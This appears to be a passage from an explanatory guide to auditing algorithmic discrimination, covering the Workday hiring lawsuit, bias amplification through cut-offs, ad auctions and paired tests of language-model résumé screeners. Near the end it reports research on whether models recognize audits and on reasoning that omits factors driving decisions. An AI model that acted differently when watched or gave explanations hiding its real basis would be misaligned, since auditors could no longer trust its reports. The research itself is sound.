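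Language ability could be worth using as an input because it may predict real errors: someone who reads Dutch poorly is more likely to fill in a form wrongly. But misreading a form isn't fraud, and the city could prevent many of these errors by translating the form, which would be cheaper and kinder than an investigation.

Caseworkers' impressions are harder to defend. One input was a person's ability to convince and influence others, and people who seemed shy could get higher scores. If caseworkers judged immigrants more harshly, their prejudice would enter the model through an input whose name doesn't suggest a link to ethnicity. Experts consulted by Lighthouse Reports said the model was only marginally better than choosing people at random. Random checks would therefore have found almost as much fraud without singling out any group.

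Amazon's experimental résumé tool shows why removing known proxies may not be enough. In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that the company had trained models on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and résumés from graduates of two women's colleges. It also favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

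Amazon made its hiring tool neutral toward the terms it had found to indicate sex, but could not be sure the models wouldn't sort applicants by sex in other ways. It eventually disbanded the team. With tens of thousands of terms as inputs, there could be thousands of weak proxies, and no list of forbidden words would cover them. Language models can pick up similar signals from names and dialect.

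ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* describes the tool as filtering out women's résumés, which probably overstates its effect. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, although Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations. The case is good evidence of what such a model can learn, but there is no public evidence that any particular woman was denied a job because of the tool.

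### Race in X-rays

A person can read a résumé and guess which inputs reveal sex, but radiologists can't tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) showed that ordinary image models can. Models trained to predict patients' self-reported race reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data.

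The researchers tested whether body-mass index or the patients' mix of diseases could explain the result. Neither could, since body-mass index gave an AUC of only 0.55 and disease mix gave 0.61. The models still predicted the trait after the researchers blurred the images or filtered out much of their detail, which suggests that the information isn't confined to one feature that a developer could erase.

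This study also predicted the trait from the inputs, and it has the same limitation. The researchers trained their models to find race, so the result didn't show that a model trained to find disease would use race. Glocker and colleagues, who also re-examined the missed diagnoses on chest X-rays, warned in 2023 that recovering race from a disease model's internal features doesn't prove that the model relies on race, because that information might not affect the diagnosis.

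Yang and colleagues (2024) found stronger evidence of such reliance in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, which compared many disease models and concluded that they use demographic shortcuts. Training methods that suppressed the shortcuts narrowed the gaps between groups on data like the training data. But the fairest model on that data was often not the fairest at a new hospital. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer there. A hospital therefore can't rely on a vendor's correction without testing it on its own patients.

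Some of the information about race in a chest X-ray may come from how staff took it. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that technical settings affected the models' predictions of race. Calibrating a disease model to account for these settings, without using data on race, made it less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. This is encouraging because hospitals usually record these settings and can correct for them more easily than for an unknown signal spread across the image.

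### Mobley v. Workday

The main US lawsuit over AI hiring tools will test whether a court can deal with proxies in a system that applicants can't inspect. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and that every employer had rejected him. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

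Mobley alleges that tools like Workday's can infer a protected trait from inputs such as postal code and college. His résumé shows he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so it could reveal his race, sex and approximate age. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that the software could infer his race and age from such facts. She was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume his factual allegations were true.

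Workday argued that federal law didn't cover it because it only supplied software. Lin disagreed, because the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to the company the traditional job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker isn't an agent, because its program has no part in deciding whom to hire.

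Lin also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. They acknowledged that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Without agent liability, seemingly nobody would be liable. But Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds candidates for employers.

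The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, citing guidance it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

In May 2025, Judge Lin let other applicants join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform from September 24, 2020, and were denied employment recommendations. Lin reasoned that the applicants shared the same central question, whether the recommendation system has a disparate impact on older applicants, even though they had applied to different employers. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the standard at this first stage is low and that Workday could ask her to reconsider once both sides had gathered evidence.

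In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age-discrimination statute lets job applicants, not just employees, bring disparate-impact claims. She dismissed the disability claim of another plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, because it contained no facts about how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. The plaintiffs then amended their complaint. According to HR Dive (2026), they alleged that the tools use gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment, all of which they say are commonly correlated with conditions such as cancer and asthma.

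On June 22 Lin allowed that claim to proceed. She also held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly runs its screening from its headquarters in the state. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she refused to dismiss the claim about "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps. But *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, shows that the dispute over the proxy claim was procedural. Workday had argued that the plaintiffs had no permission to add a new proxy theory, and Lin found that they did. She did not decide whether Workday's software uses employment gaps, or how well they identify people who have been ill.

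Even if the software penalizes gaps, the effect on the group could be modest. Suppose 30% of applicants with a serious past illness have a gap, compared with 10% of other applicants, and a tool passes 20% of people with a gap and 40% of those without one. It will pass 34% of the first group and 38% of the second, a ratio of 0.89, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But an applicant whose illness caused a gap has half the chance of passing that she would have had without it. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts criteria that tend to screen out an individual with a disability, so a small difference between groups may not defeat her claim. An employer could answer that recent experience matters for the job, which would be easier to show for a surgeon than for a receptionist.

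Workday denies all the claims. It told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", that its tools don't make hiring decisions, and that it tests them rigorously for harm to protected groups. Looking only at qualifications doesn't rule out proxies, because a qualification such as a college degree can also reveal race. Workday could use its testing to address the allegation about proxies if it published results by group for each feature.

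The plaintiffs asked Lin on September 14 to certify the suit as a class action. They cite testimony that employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications and made more than 27 million offers in 2024, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If each application had that chance of success, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be about 1 in 2,700. With a 2% chance, however, it would be 13%, and people who apply for 100 jobs probably have worse prospects than average. Mobley's rejections were a reasonable basis for investigating the software, but they aren't enough on their own to show that it discriminated.

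On November 10, Workday opposed the class action and asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of these people, and that two different companies built the challenged features, which each customer configures for itself. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and that the expert didn't analyze age because the data the parties exchanged doesn't include it. If those records contain graduation years, an expert could estimate age from them, using the same proxy that Mobley says the software can use.

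Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' accounts would look similar whether or not the features did harm, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections. A better comparison would measure, among all applicants to each employer, how the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants changed after the employer switched a feature on. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

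## Checking the objective and the cut-off

A system can widen a gap between groups even if it has an accurate label, plenty of good data and no troublesome proxies. The cause may be its cut-off or its objective, which is the quantity that training is designed to minimize or maximize. An investigator can test either explanation by changing the relevant setting and keeping the records the same.

### When one rule has to serve two groups

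When two groups need different rules, training that minimizes the average error tends to favor the larger group's rule, as at Dolores Quinn's bank. Suppose a company hires technicians on a written test. The scores of 900 applicants in group A are spread evenly from 100 to 200, and those who score at least 160 can do the job. The 100 applicants in group B take the test in their second language, which lowers each of their scores by 10 points but doesn't affect how well they do the job. Their scores are spread evenly from 90 to 190, and those who score at least 150 can do the job. In each group, 40% of applicants can do the job.

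| Cut-off | Group A passing | Group B passing | Mistakes in group A | Mistakes in group B | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 40% | 30% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 155 | 45% | 35% | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| 150 | 50% | 40% | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Each point the cut-off drops below 160 lets in nine unsuitable people from group A for every additional suitable person from group B, so the program picks 160 rather than a lower compromise. The model then classifies 99% of applicants correctly, but it rejects a quarter of the suitable people in group B. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would give the same cut-off, so a shortage of examples is not the cause.

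*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) describes a similar problem in the automated scoring of English language learners. It splits amplification relative to the labels into two kinds of error. The share of a group that gets high scores equals the share labeled high, plus the share wrongly given high scores, minus the share wrongly denied them. Amplification therefore arises when the model gives other students too many high scores and the learners too few. Among the technicians, the only contributing error is the model's wrongful rejection of 10% of group B, so the amplification is 10 points.

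Longer training may help with complex models. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how standard training can produce a model that mostly learns the majority's traits, and derives a minimum amount of extra training needed to get past that stage. A developer who stops once the average error levels off may stop too early for the smaller group.

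An auditor would see high overall accuracy, with errors concentrated in the smaller group. The direct test is to train a separate model for each group, as in *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017). If the smaller group's errors fall, the shared rule was the cause. If they don't, the test is inconclusive, because the group may have too few records to train its own model, a problem that *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) also raises.

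Separate models for each group are safer as a test than as a remedy. *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019) found that they can significantly harm one group when no rule fits each group perfectly. Title VII also forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests by race, sex or national origin. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* proposes a single model that improves results for whichever group has the worst errors. For the technicians, that means a cut-off of 155, which misjudges 5% of each group but a total of 50 people instead of 10. Offering the test in the applicants' own language would avoid this choice.

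### When the model has to pick one answer

Suppose two-thirds of the pictures of people cooking show women, and a model has no other clue to the cook's sex. It is right 67% of the time if it always answers "woman", but only 56% of the time if it matches the data's proportions by answering "woman" for a random two-thirds of the pictures. An objective that rewards accuracy therefore pushes the model to answer "woman" for every picture. Even if hair length indicates the right sex in 60% of pictures, the model still does better by ignoring it. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that even the most accurate possible model may unavoidably amplify an imbalance when its inputs are less informative about the answer than the overall proportions are.

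In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured this effect in a model that labels what people in photographs are doing and whether they are men or women. For each activity, they took the sex that was more common in the training pictures and calculated how much its share increased in the model's predictions. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training data and 84% in the predictions, an amplification of 17 points. The average over 212 activities was 5 points, although fewer than half showed any amplification. They then adjusted the predictions as a batch to bring each activity's ratio closer to the training data, which cut the average amplification by about 40% and barely changed accuracy.

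Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found an even simpler remedy for a second model from that study, one that labels objects. The model identified a man in 75.6% of pictures, but only 71.2% showed one. They moved the cut-off until the two figures matched, and the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The original adjustment had reduced it only to 0.021.

They also showed that the 2017 measure combines two faults, predicting objects from a person's sex and predicting sex from objects. Men appeared in 70% of the training pictures with keyboards and 83% of the predicted ones. This increase came from the second fault, as the model predicted "man" from the keyboard but predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men. The part that predicts sex needed repair, or removal, since few applications have any use for it.

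*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) investigated when models amplify bias. The researchers made artificial groups by inverting some images, and controlled how often images with each correct answer were inverted. Models amplified the link between group and answer mainly when the group was easier to recognize than the answer. They relied on the group early in training and less as they learned the task. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that models had to predict whether an image was inverted, models early in training weakened the link instead. Very small models amplified the link more than medium-sized ones, and in some tests so did very large ones.

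Hiring may resemble the bad case, because a model can often infer an applicant's sex from a résumé more easily than it can infer their ability. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments covered only image tasks with two possible answers.

Recent audits of systems that write about or draw people mostly use US labor statistics as the baseline, so they can't show amplification relative to the training data. Their results also conflict:

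- *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found that language models describe too few women in mostly male occupations and too many in mostly female ones, as a preference for the likeliest answer would predict.
- In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), the median share of men among the characters that each of ten language models invented was below 20%, compared with 47% in the labor data.
- *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that women made up 1% to 18% of the scientists drawn by image generators, but 48% of real ones.
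- In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026), four models that saw pictures with no clear sign of the worker's sex called hairdressers male 88% to 97% of the time. In the US, 92% of hairdressers are women.

A preference for the most likely answer could turn a slim majority of male scientists into a huge one, but so could training pictures with few women. That preference can't easily explain the results for hairdressers, since the most likely answer there is "woman". Those models seem to have a different fault, a general default to "male".

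The choice of baseline can even reverse the finding. Wang and Russakovsky tested how one language model linked pronouns to occupations. The same outputs amplified bias when compared with equal use of "he" and "she", amplified it less when compared with Wikipedia, and reduced it when compared with labor statistics. An amplification score of zero also doesn't show that a system is fair. COMPAS showed almost no amplification relative to its data at nearly every cut-off, yet its false positive rates differed widely between groups.

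An auditor can check for this mechanism by comparing the model's average probability with its final answers. If the model gives "woman" an average probability of 67% but answers "woman" 84% of the time, the forced choice is the likely cause, and moving the cut-off should shrink the gap. For image generators, *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) shows that changing the generation settings can reduce bias without retraining. The auditor should repeat each test on several trained copies of the model, because Wang and Russakovsky found that equally accurate copies can differ considerably in bias by chance.

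### How strict cut-offs magnify small differences

Suppose the scores of two groups follow bell curves of the same width, and group B's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower. The groups overlap so much that a random member of group B outscores a random member of group A 44% of the time. How much the difference matters depends on how many people the organization selects:

| Share of group A selected | Share of group B selected | Ratio | Gap (points) |
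|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 0.96 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 | 3.1 |
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.61 | 0.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The ratio drops below four-fifths once the organization selects fewer than about 36% of group A, even though nobody's score has changed. The gap in percentage points is largest when the cut-off is near the middle, and it shrinks as the cut-off tightens. A company that tightens its cut-off could therefore truthfully report a smaller gap while group B's relative chances get worse.

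Automation can tighten a cut-off without anyone intending it. Suppose an employer's staff used to read 100 applications and interview 10 people, and a model now picks 10 from 500. The ratio falls from about 0.69 to 0.61 even if the model scores every applicant exactly as the staff would have.

A strict cut-off can also exclude more of one group than another when their average scores are equal. If a model has less information about group B than about group A, it will tend to score group B's members closer to the average. Suppose this makes the spread of group B's scores 10% narrower than group A's. A cut-off that selects half of group A will then also select half of group B, but one that selects 2% of group A will select only 1.1% of group B. The remedy in that case is better information about group B.

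An auditor can detect this by calculating the selection ratio at every possible cut-off. If the ratio starts near 1 and falls smoothly as the cut-off gets stricter, this suggests that the strict cut-off is magnifying a small difference in scores. To test a remedy, the organization could fill the same number of places by lottery from everyone in the top tenth, which would select 1.4% of group B instead of 1.2%. Whether this lowers the quality of hires depends on whether the score can distinguish excellent candidates from very good ones. If past hires from across the top tenth did equally well, a strict cut-off increases the disparity without producing better hires.

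### Who gets to see the advertisement

People can't apply for a job they never hear about, and an audit of the employer's hiring model won't count them. Online platforms decide who sees each advertisement, usually by an automatic auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula Meta uses to rank the ads competing for a user:

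total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. Suppose a job ad bids $2 per click, and the system predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Ignoring ad quality, the ad is worth 6 cents for a man and 4 cents for a woman. If its only rival is worth 5 cents for everyone, the job ad is shown to all of the men and none of the women. Real auctions have many rivals, so the skew is rarely total, but the winner-takes-all rule exaggerates a small difference just as a forced answer does.

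Price can cause a skew even if men and women are equally interested. If a cosmetics company will pay 8 cents to reach women, the job ad loses the auction for them whenever its predicted click rate is below 4%. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found this effect in *Algorithmic Bias?*, a field test of an ad for careers in science and technology. The ad was meant to be gender-neutral, but fewer women than men saw it because young women are expensive to reach. In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali and colleagues showed that an ad's budget and its content each significantly skewed delivery on Facebook, even when the advertiser's targeting was inclusive.

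An auditor can test whether ad prices or predicted interest caused a skew by running several job ads with the same budget and targeting. High prices for women's attention should push every ad toward men, while predicted interest should push some jobs toward men and others toward women. The campaign group Global Witness ran real job ads on Facebook with neutral wording and pictures. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, ads for electricians and mechanics went mainly to men, and ads for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women. Price alone can't explain skews in both directions, so predicted interest is the more likely cause.

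Rights bodies in two countries have since ruled against Meta. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Meta's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes and that the company should have monitored and adjusted it, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. A lawyer for the complainants told Anadolu Ajansı that Meta had acknowledged at the hearing that the algorithm uses sex, age, interests and location. The institute did not find age discrimination. In October 2025, France's rights watchdog found indirect sex discrimination, and Meta rejected the ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

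In June 2022 Meta settled a housing discrimination suit by the US Department of Justice. It paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to change its ad auction by building what it calls the Variance Reduction System. The system compares each group's share of an ad's views with its share of all ad views among the people the advertiser targeted. If men got 40% of the ad's views but 50% of all ad views in that audience, the variance is 10%. The system then raises or lowers bids to close the gap. The settlement required a racial variance of no more than 10% for 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views.

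Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads, declaring one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch on the correction. In the 18 pairs they checked for racial variance, it was above 10% for every ad without the correction and below 10% for every ad with it. They had to estimate the target from the corrected ads' own average, which may make those ads look closer to the target than they were. Still, the corrected ads for golf and for a hair product associated with Black women reached similar audiences, which is good evidence that the auction caused much of the skew.

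The correction also made ads reach about 10% fewer people and raised the cost per person by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. The researchers avoided these losses by splitting the advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at lower cost.

The settlement's terms have other gaps. They measure balance by views instead of people, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as balanced. They also treat all ads above the minimum size alike. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% had 79% of the views, so Meta could in principle meet the racial target while leaving the ads with most of the views uncorrected.

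Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where it apparently had much less effect. Without the correction, about 60% to 65% of the hair-product ad's views went to Black users. The share was 43% to 44% when the researchers declared it as a housing ad, and 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad. The settlement did not cover job or credit ads, and court oversight of the housing system was due to run through June 27, 2026, according to the US Department of Justice.

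## Testing language models that judge people

Dolores Quinn's bank built its model from its own loan records, so an investigator can check the label, the data, the inputs and the cut-off separately. Some employers now screen applications with a general-purpose language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. It didn't learn from the employer's past decisions, and outsiders usually can't inspect the text it learned from. But an investigator can cheaply send it thousands of applications that differ in only one respect, so the paired test is the main way to check it for discrimination.

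### How a general model comes to judge applicants

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. The developer then trains it further to give answers that people rate highly, often using a second program, called a reward model, to score the answers. To make a screening tool, an employer or vendor only has to write a prompt. In their prompt, Gao and colleagues told the model to act as a human-resources manager, gave it a job posting and one candidate's profile, and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. Nothing in this process defines a good hire, so there is no label to check.

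Bias can enter at each stage of training and through the prompt. Pretraining text associates groups with particular jobs and traits, and it contains little writing in some dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections, partly because quality filters remove it. Later training can suppress a bias or overcorrect it. It can also add to the bias, since reward models often give lower scores to texts in African American English. Finally, one prompt can bring out a preference that another doesn't.

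### A paired test, step by step

Gao and colleagues started with 6,006 real US job postings and created four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They submitted each profile separately, using a setting that makes the model return its most probable answer. This gave them 24,024 pairs of decisions per model.

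Only the discordant pairs, in which the two candidates got different answers, provide evidence of a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, said yes only to the white name in 953 pairs and only to the Black name in 443. The gap in callback rates is therefore (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If the model had no preference on average, the 1,396 discordant pairs should have split about evenly, with 698 on each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With *b* and *c* as the two counts:

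χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*) = (510 − 1)²/1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance almost certainly doesn't explain a value of 186. The test treats all pairs as independent, but four pairs shared each posting, so Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings and got a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

A gap this certain can still be small. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91% of candidates, so the ratio of callback rates was about 0.98, which easily satisfies the four-fifths rule. The disparity looks worse in the rejection rates, which were roughly 10% for Black names and 8% for white names. The gap is larger than the 1.6 points Gao and colleagues cite for human recruiters, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because recruiters call back a far smaller share of applicants.

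### The direction changed after 2023

Gao and colleagues ran the same test on 13 later models. Nine significantly favored Black names, although two of those results would not be significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear preference. Ten of the 12 later models they tested for sex bias favored women. The table shows six of the models. A positive gap means the model favored white names or men, and an asterisk marks a gap that chance could explain.

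| Model | Released | Yes only to white name | Yes only to Black name | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
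| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

The researchers suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the bias in pretraining text and then moved closer to neutral. The three OpenAI models fit that account, but GLM-5.1 doesn't, and only one model in the study dates from 2023. Factors other than release date also matter, since a larger Llama model from the same year as Llama-3.1-8B had a race gap of only −0.16 points. A model that favors Black names still treats applicants differently by race, so the reversal doesn't make these products fair.

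The average result for GPT-5.4-mini is less reassuring than it looks, because changing the name changed the decision in 1,775 pairs, more than for GPT-3.5-turbo. The changes went in both directions about equally, so they largely cancel out in the average. Some may be noise, because a model can answer the same prompt differently even at this setting. An auditor can measure the noise by submitting each profile twice under the same name. If changing the name alters far more decisions than resubmitting does, individual names matter even though neither group loses on average.

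### Hiring, lending and triage in one experiment

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether an audit's result depends on how the auditor asks the question. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The main experiment used 12 profiles in each field and 40 names that signaled sex and one of four racial or ethnic groups. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in sets of four.

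The researchers planned 36 contrasts, making four group comparisons in each combination of three fields and three formats. None was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points, and the overall rate was 56%.

In the lending test, the models read consumer credit files and approved 56% of them. Black names got ratings 0.045 points higher than white names on the five-point scale. In the triage test, the models decided which emergency patients to escalate to urgent care, and the corresponding difference was 0.003 points. Both differences are tiny, but the ranking results were less precise. The aid benchmark had reported a penalty of 0.067 positions for Asian names, while the smallest effect the new test could reliably detect was 0.13 positions in lending and 0.23 in triage. The test could therefore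 have missed a penalty as large as the published one in either field.

The researchers also checked whether their method could detect bias by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but couldn't distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. Few audits include this check. Without it, when an audit finds no bias, a reader can't tell whether the model is fair or the test is too insensitive to detect the bias.

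### Position effects and audits that models recognize

The order of the candidates affected their rank at least as much as any demographic trait signaled by their names. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The uncertainty is too large to conclude that order had the larger effect.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found much stronger order effects in four other models, and in the opposite direction. The researchers built 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India by adding or removing specific qualifications, so they knew which of two résumés was stronger. All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. When it came first, two of the models picked it less than half the time. If an employer submits applications in alphabetical order, this flaw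 could cause an ethnic disparity, because some surname initials are more common in some ethnic groups. Shuffling the order and averaging several runs would mostly prevent that.

Vohra and Ravikiran also investigated whether models recognize when they are being tested. When four candidates were identical except for names signaling different races, the models tied them every time. When later asked what the request was for, the models described 89% of these sets as fairness or bias tests. But they also tied every set in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, and called those fairness tests just as often. The models may therefore have tied the candidates because the applications were the same, not because they hide a preference when they recognize an audit.

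To get around this, the researchers combined the names with profiles of differing quality, balanced so that each group appeared equally often at each quality level and position. The models described only 2% of these disguised sets as fairness tests. When the question was multiple choice, they identified 70% as fairness tests, but they also identified 74% of sets with no demographic contrast, so the listed options probably prompted the answer. Ranking identical résumés side by side reveals almost nothing about a model's preferences, whether or not this is because the model recognizes the test.

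### The same résumé can win the job and lose on pay

Much of the evidence concerns callbacks, but a company may also ask a model to suggest a salary. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five mostly older models then estimated salaries, both as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher average salaries, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race varied much more from model to model.

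The male and female versions also differed in wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a second experiment on 300 résumés, Keita and colleagues swapped the identity details (name, title and pronouns) and the wording separately. These are the results for the ordinary recruiter, as a percentage of the average female salary. The figure with an asterisk could be due to chance.

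| Model | Effect of male identity details | Effect of male-coded wording | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

Changing only the name on a résumé would not have revealed the wording effect in the second column, which accounts for most of the gap in three of the four models. Whether this effect is discriminatory depends on whether women and men really describe themselves this way, and the researchers deliberately chose stereotyped words.

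Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked older models three questions about the same résumés. Women were about 14% more likely than men to get a "yes" on hiring and were rated as more qualified, but most of the models offered them lower pay. The overall pay gap was less than three cents on the dollar. An auditor who asked only about hiring would have reported a bias against men and missed the bias against women in pay.

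### Realistic prompts can bring a bias back

Most of these experiments used short, generic prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with the same kind of prompt, plus an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no bias. They then added the name, location and culture description of a real company, taken from its public careers page. With details from Meta, one Mistral model's preference for Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Racial gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Wherever a bias appeared, it favored Black and female candidates.

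Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but the gap remained when the researchers deleted them. Asking the three larger models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The stricter cut-off may have magnified a small preference.

In 63 cases, changing the candidate's race or sex changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, but its stated reasoning never mentioned either, so reading the models' explanations would not have exposed the problem. Removing names didn't solve it, because the models also favored candidates who listed Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. Derek Mobley's résumé also lists Morehouse. These models might have favored him for it, but that isn't evidence of how Workday's software works.

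The experiment used only information technology résumés and included no detailed job descriptions. Still, it is a good reason to be careful with the null result from Vohra and Ravikiran, whose prompts contained no information about an employer.

### Dialect

A name is a fairly obvious signal of race, and developers have had years to train models not to react to it. The way someone writes is a subtler signal. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the matched guise method, in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. The researchers gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English ("they be feelin too real") and one in standard English ("they feel too real"). They then asked the models what the writer was like, without ever mentioning race.

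GPT-3.5 and GPT-4's strongest associations with African Americans were all positive when the researchers asked about the group directly, but all negative when the models judged writers of African American English. The models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard instead of professor or economist, and chose the death penalty for them more often in hypothetical murder trials. Training with human feedback widened the gap between the models' responses about the group and their responses to its dialect. Tests with Appalachian English and deliberately garbled text showed that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't fully explain the result.

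Hofmann and colleagues conclude that these hidden stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in people. This is weaker evidence of amplification than it sounds, because the human studies asked people explicitly about African Americans, while the models judged samples of dialect. People also judge a speaker more harshly for using this dialect. A fair comparison would have people judge the same texts as the models.

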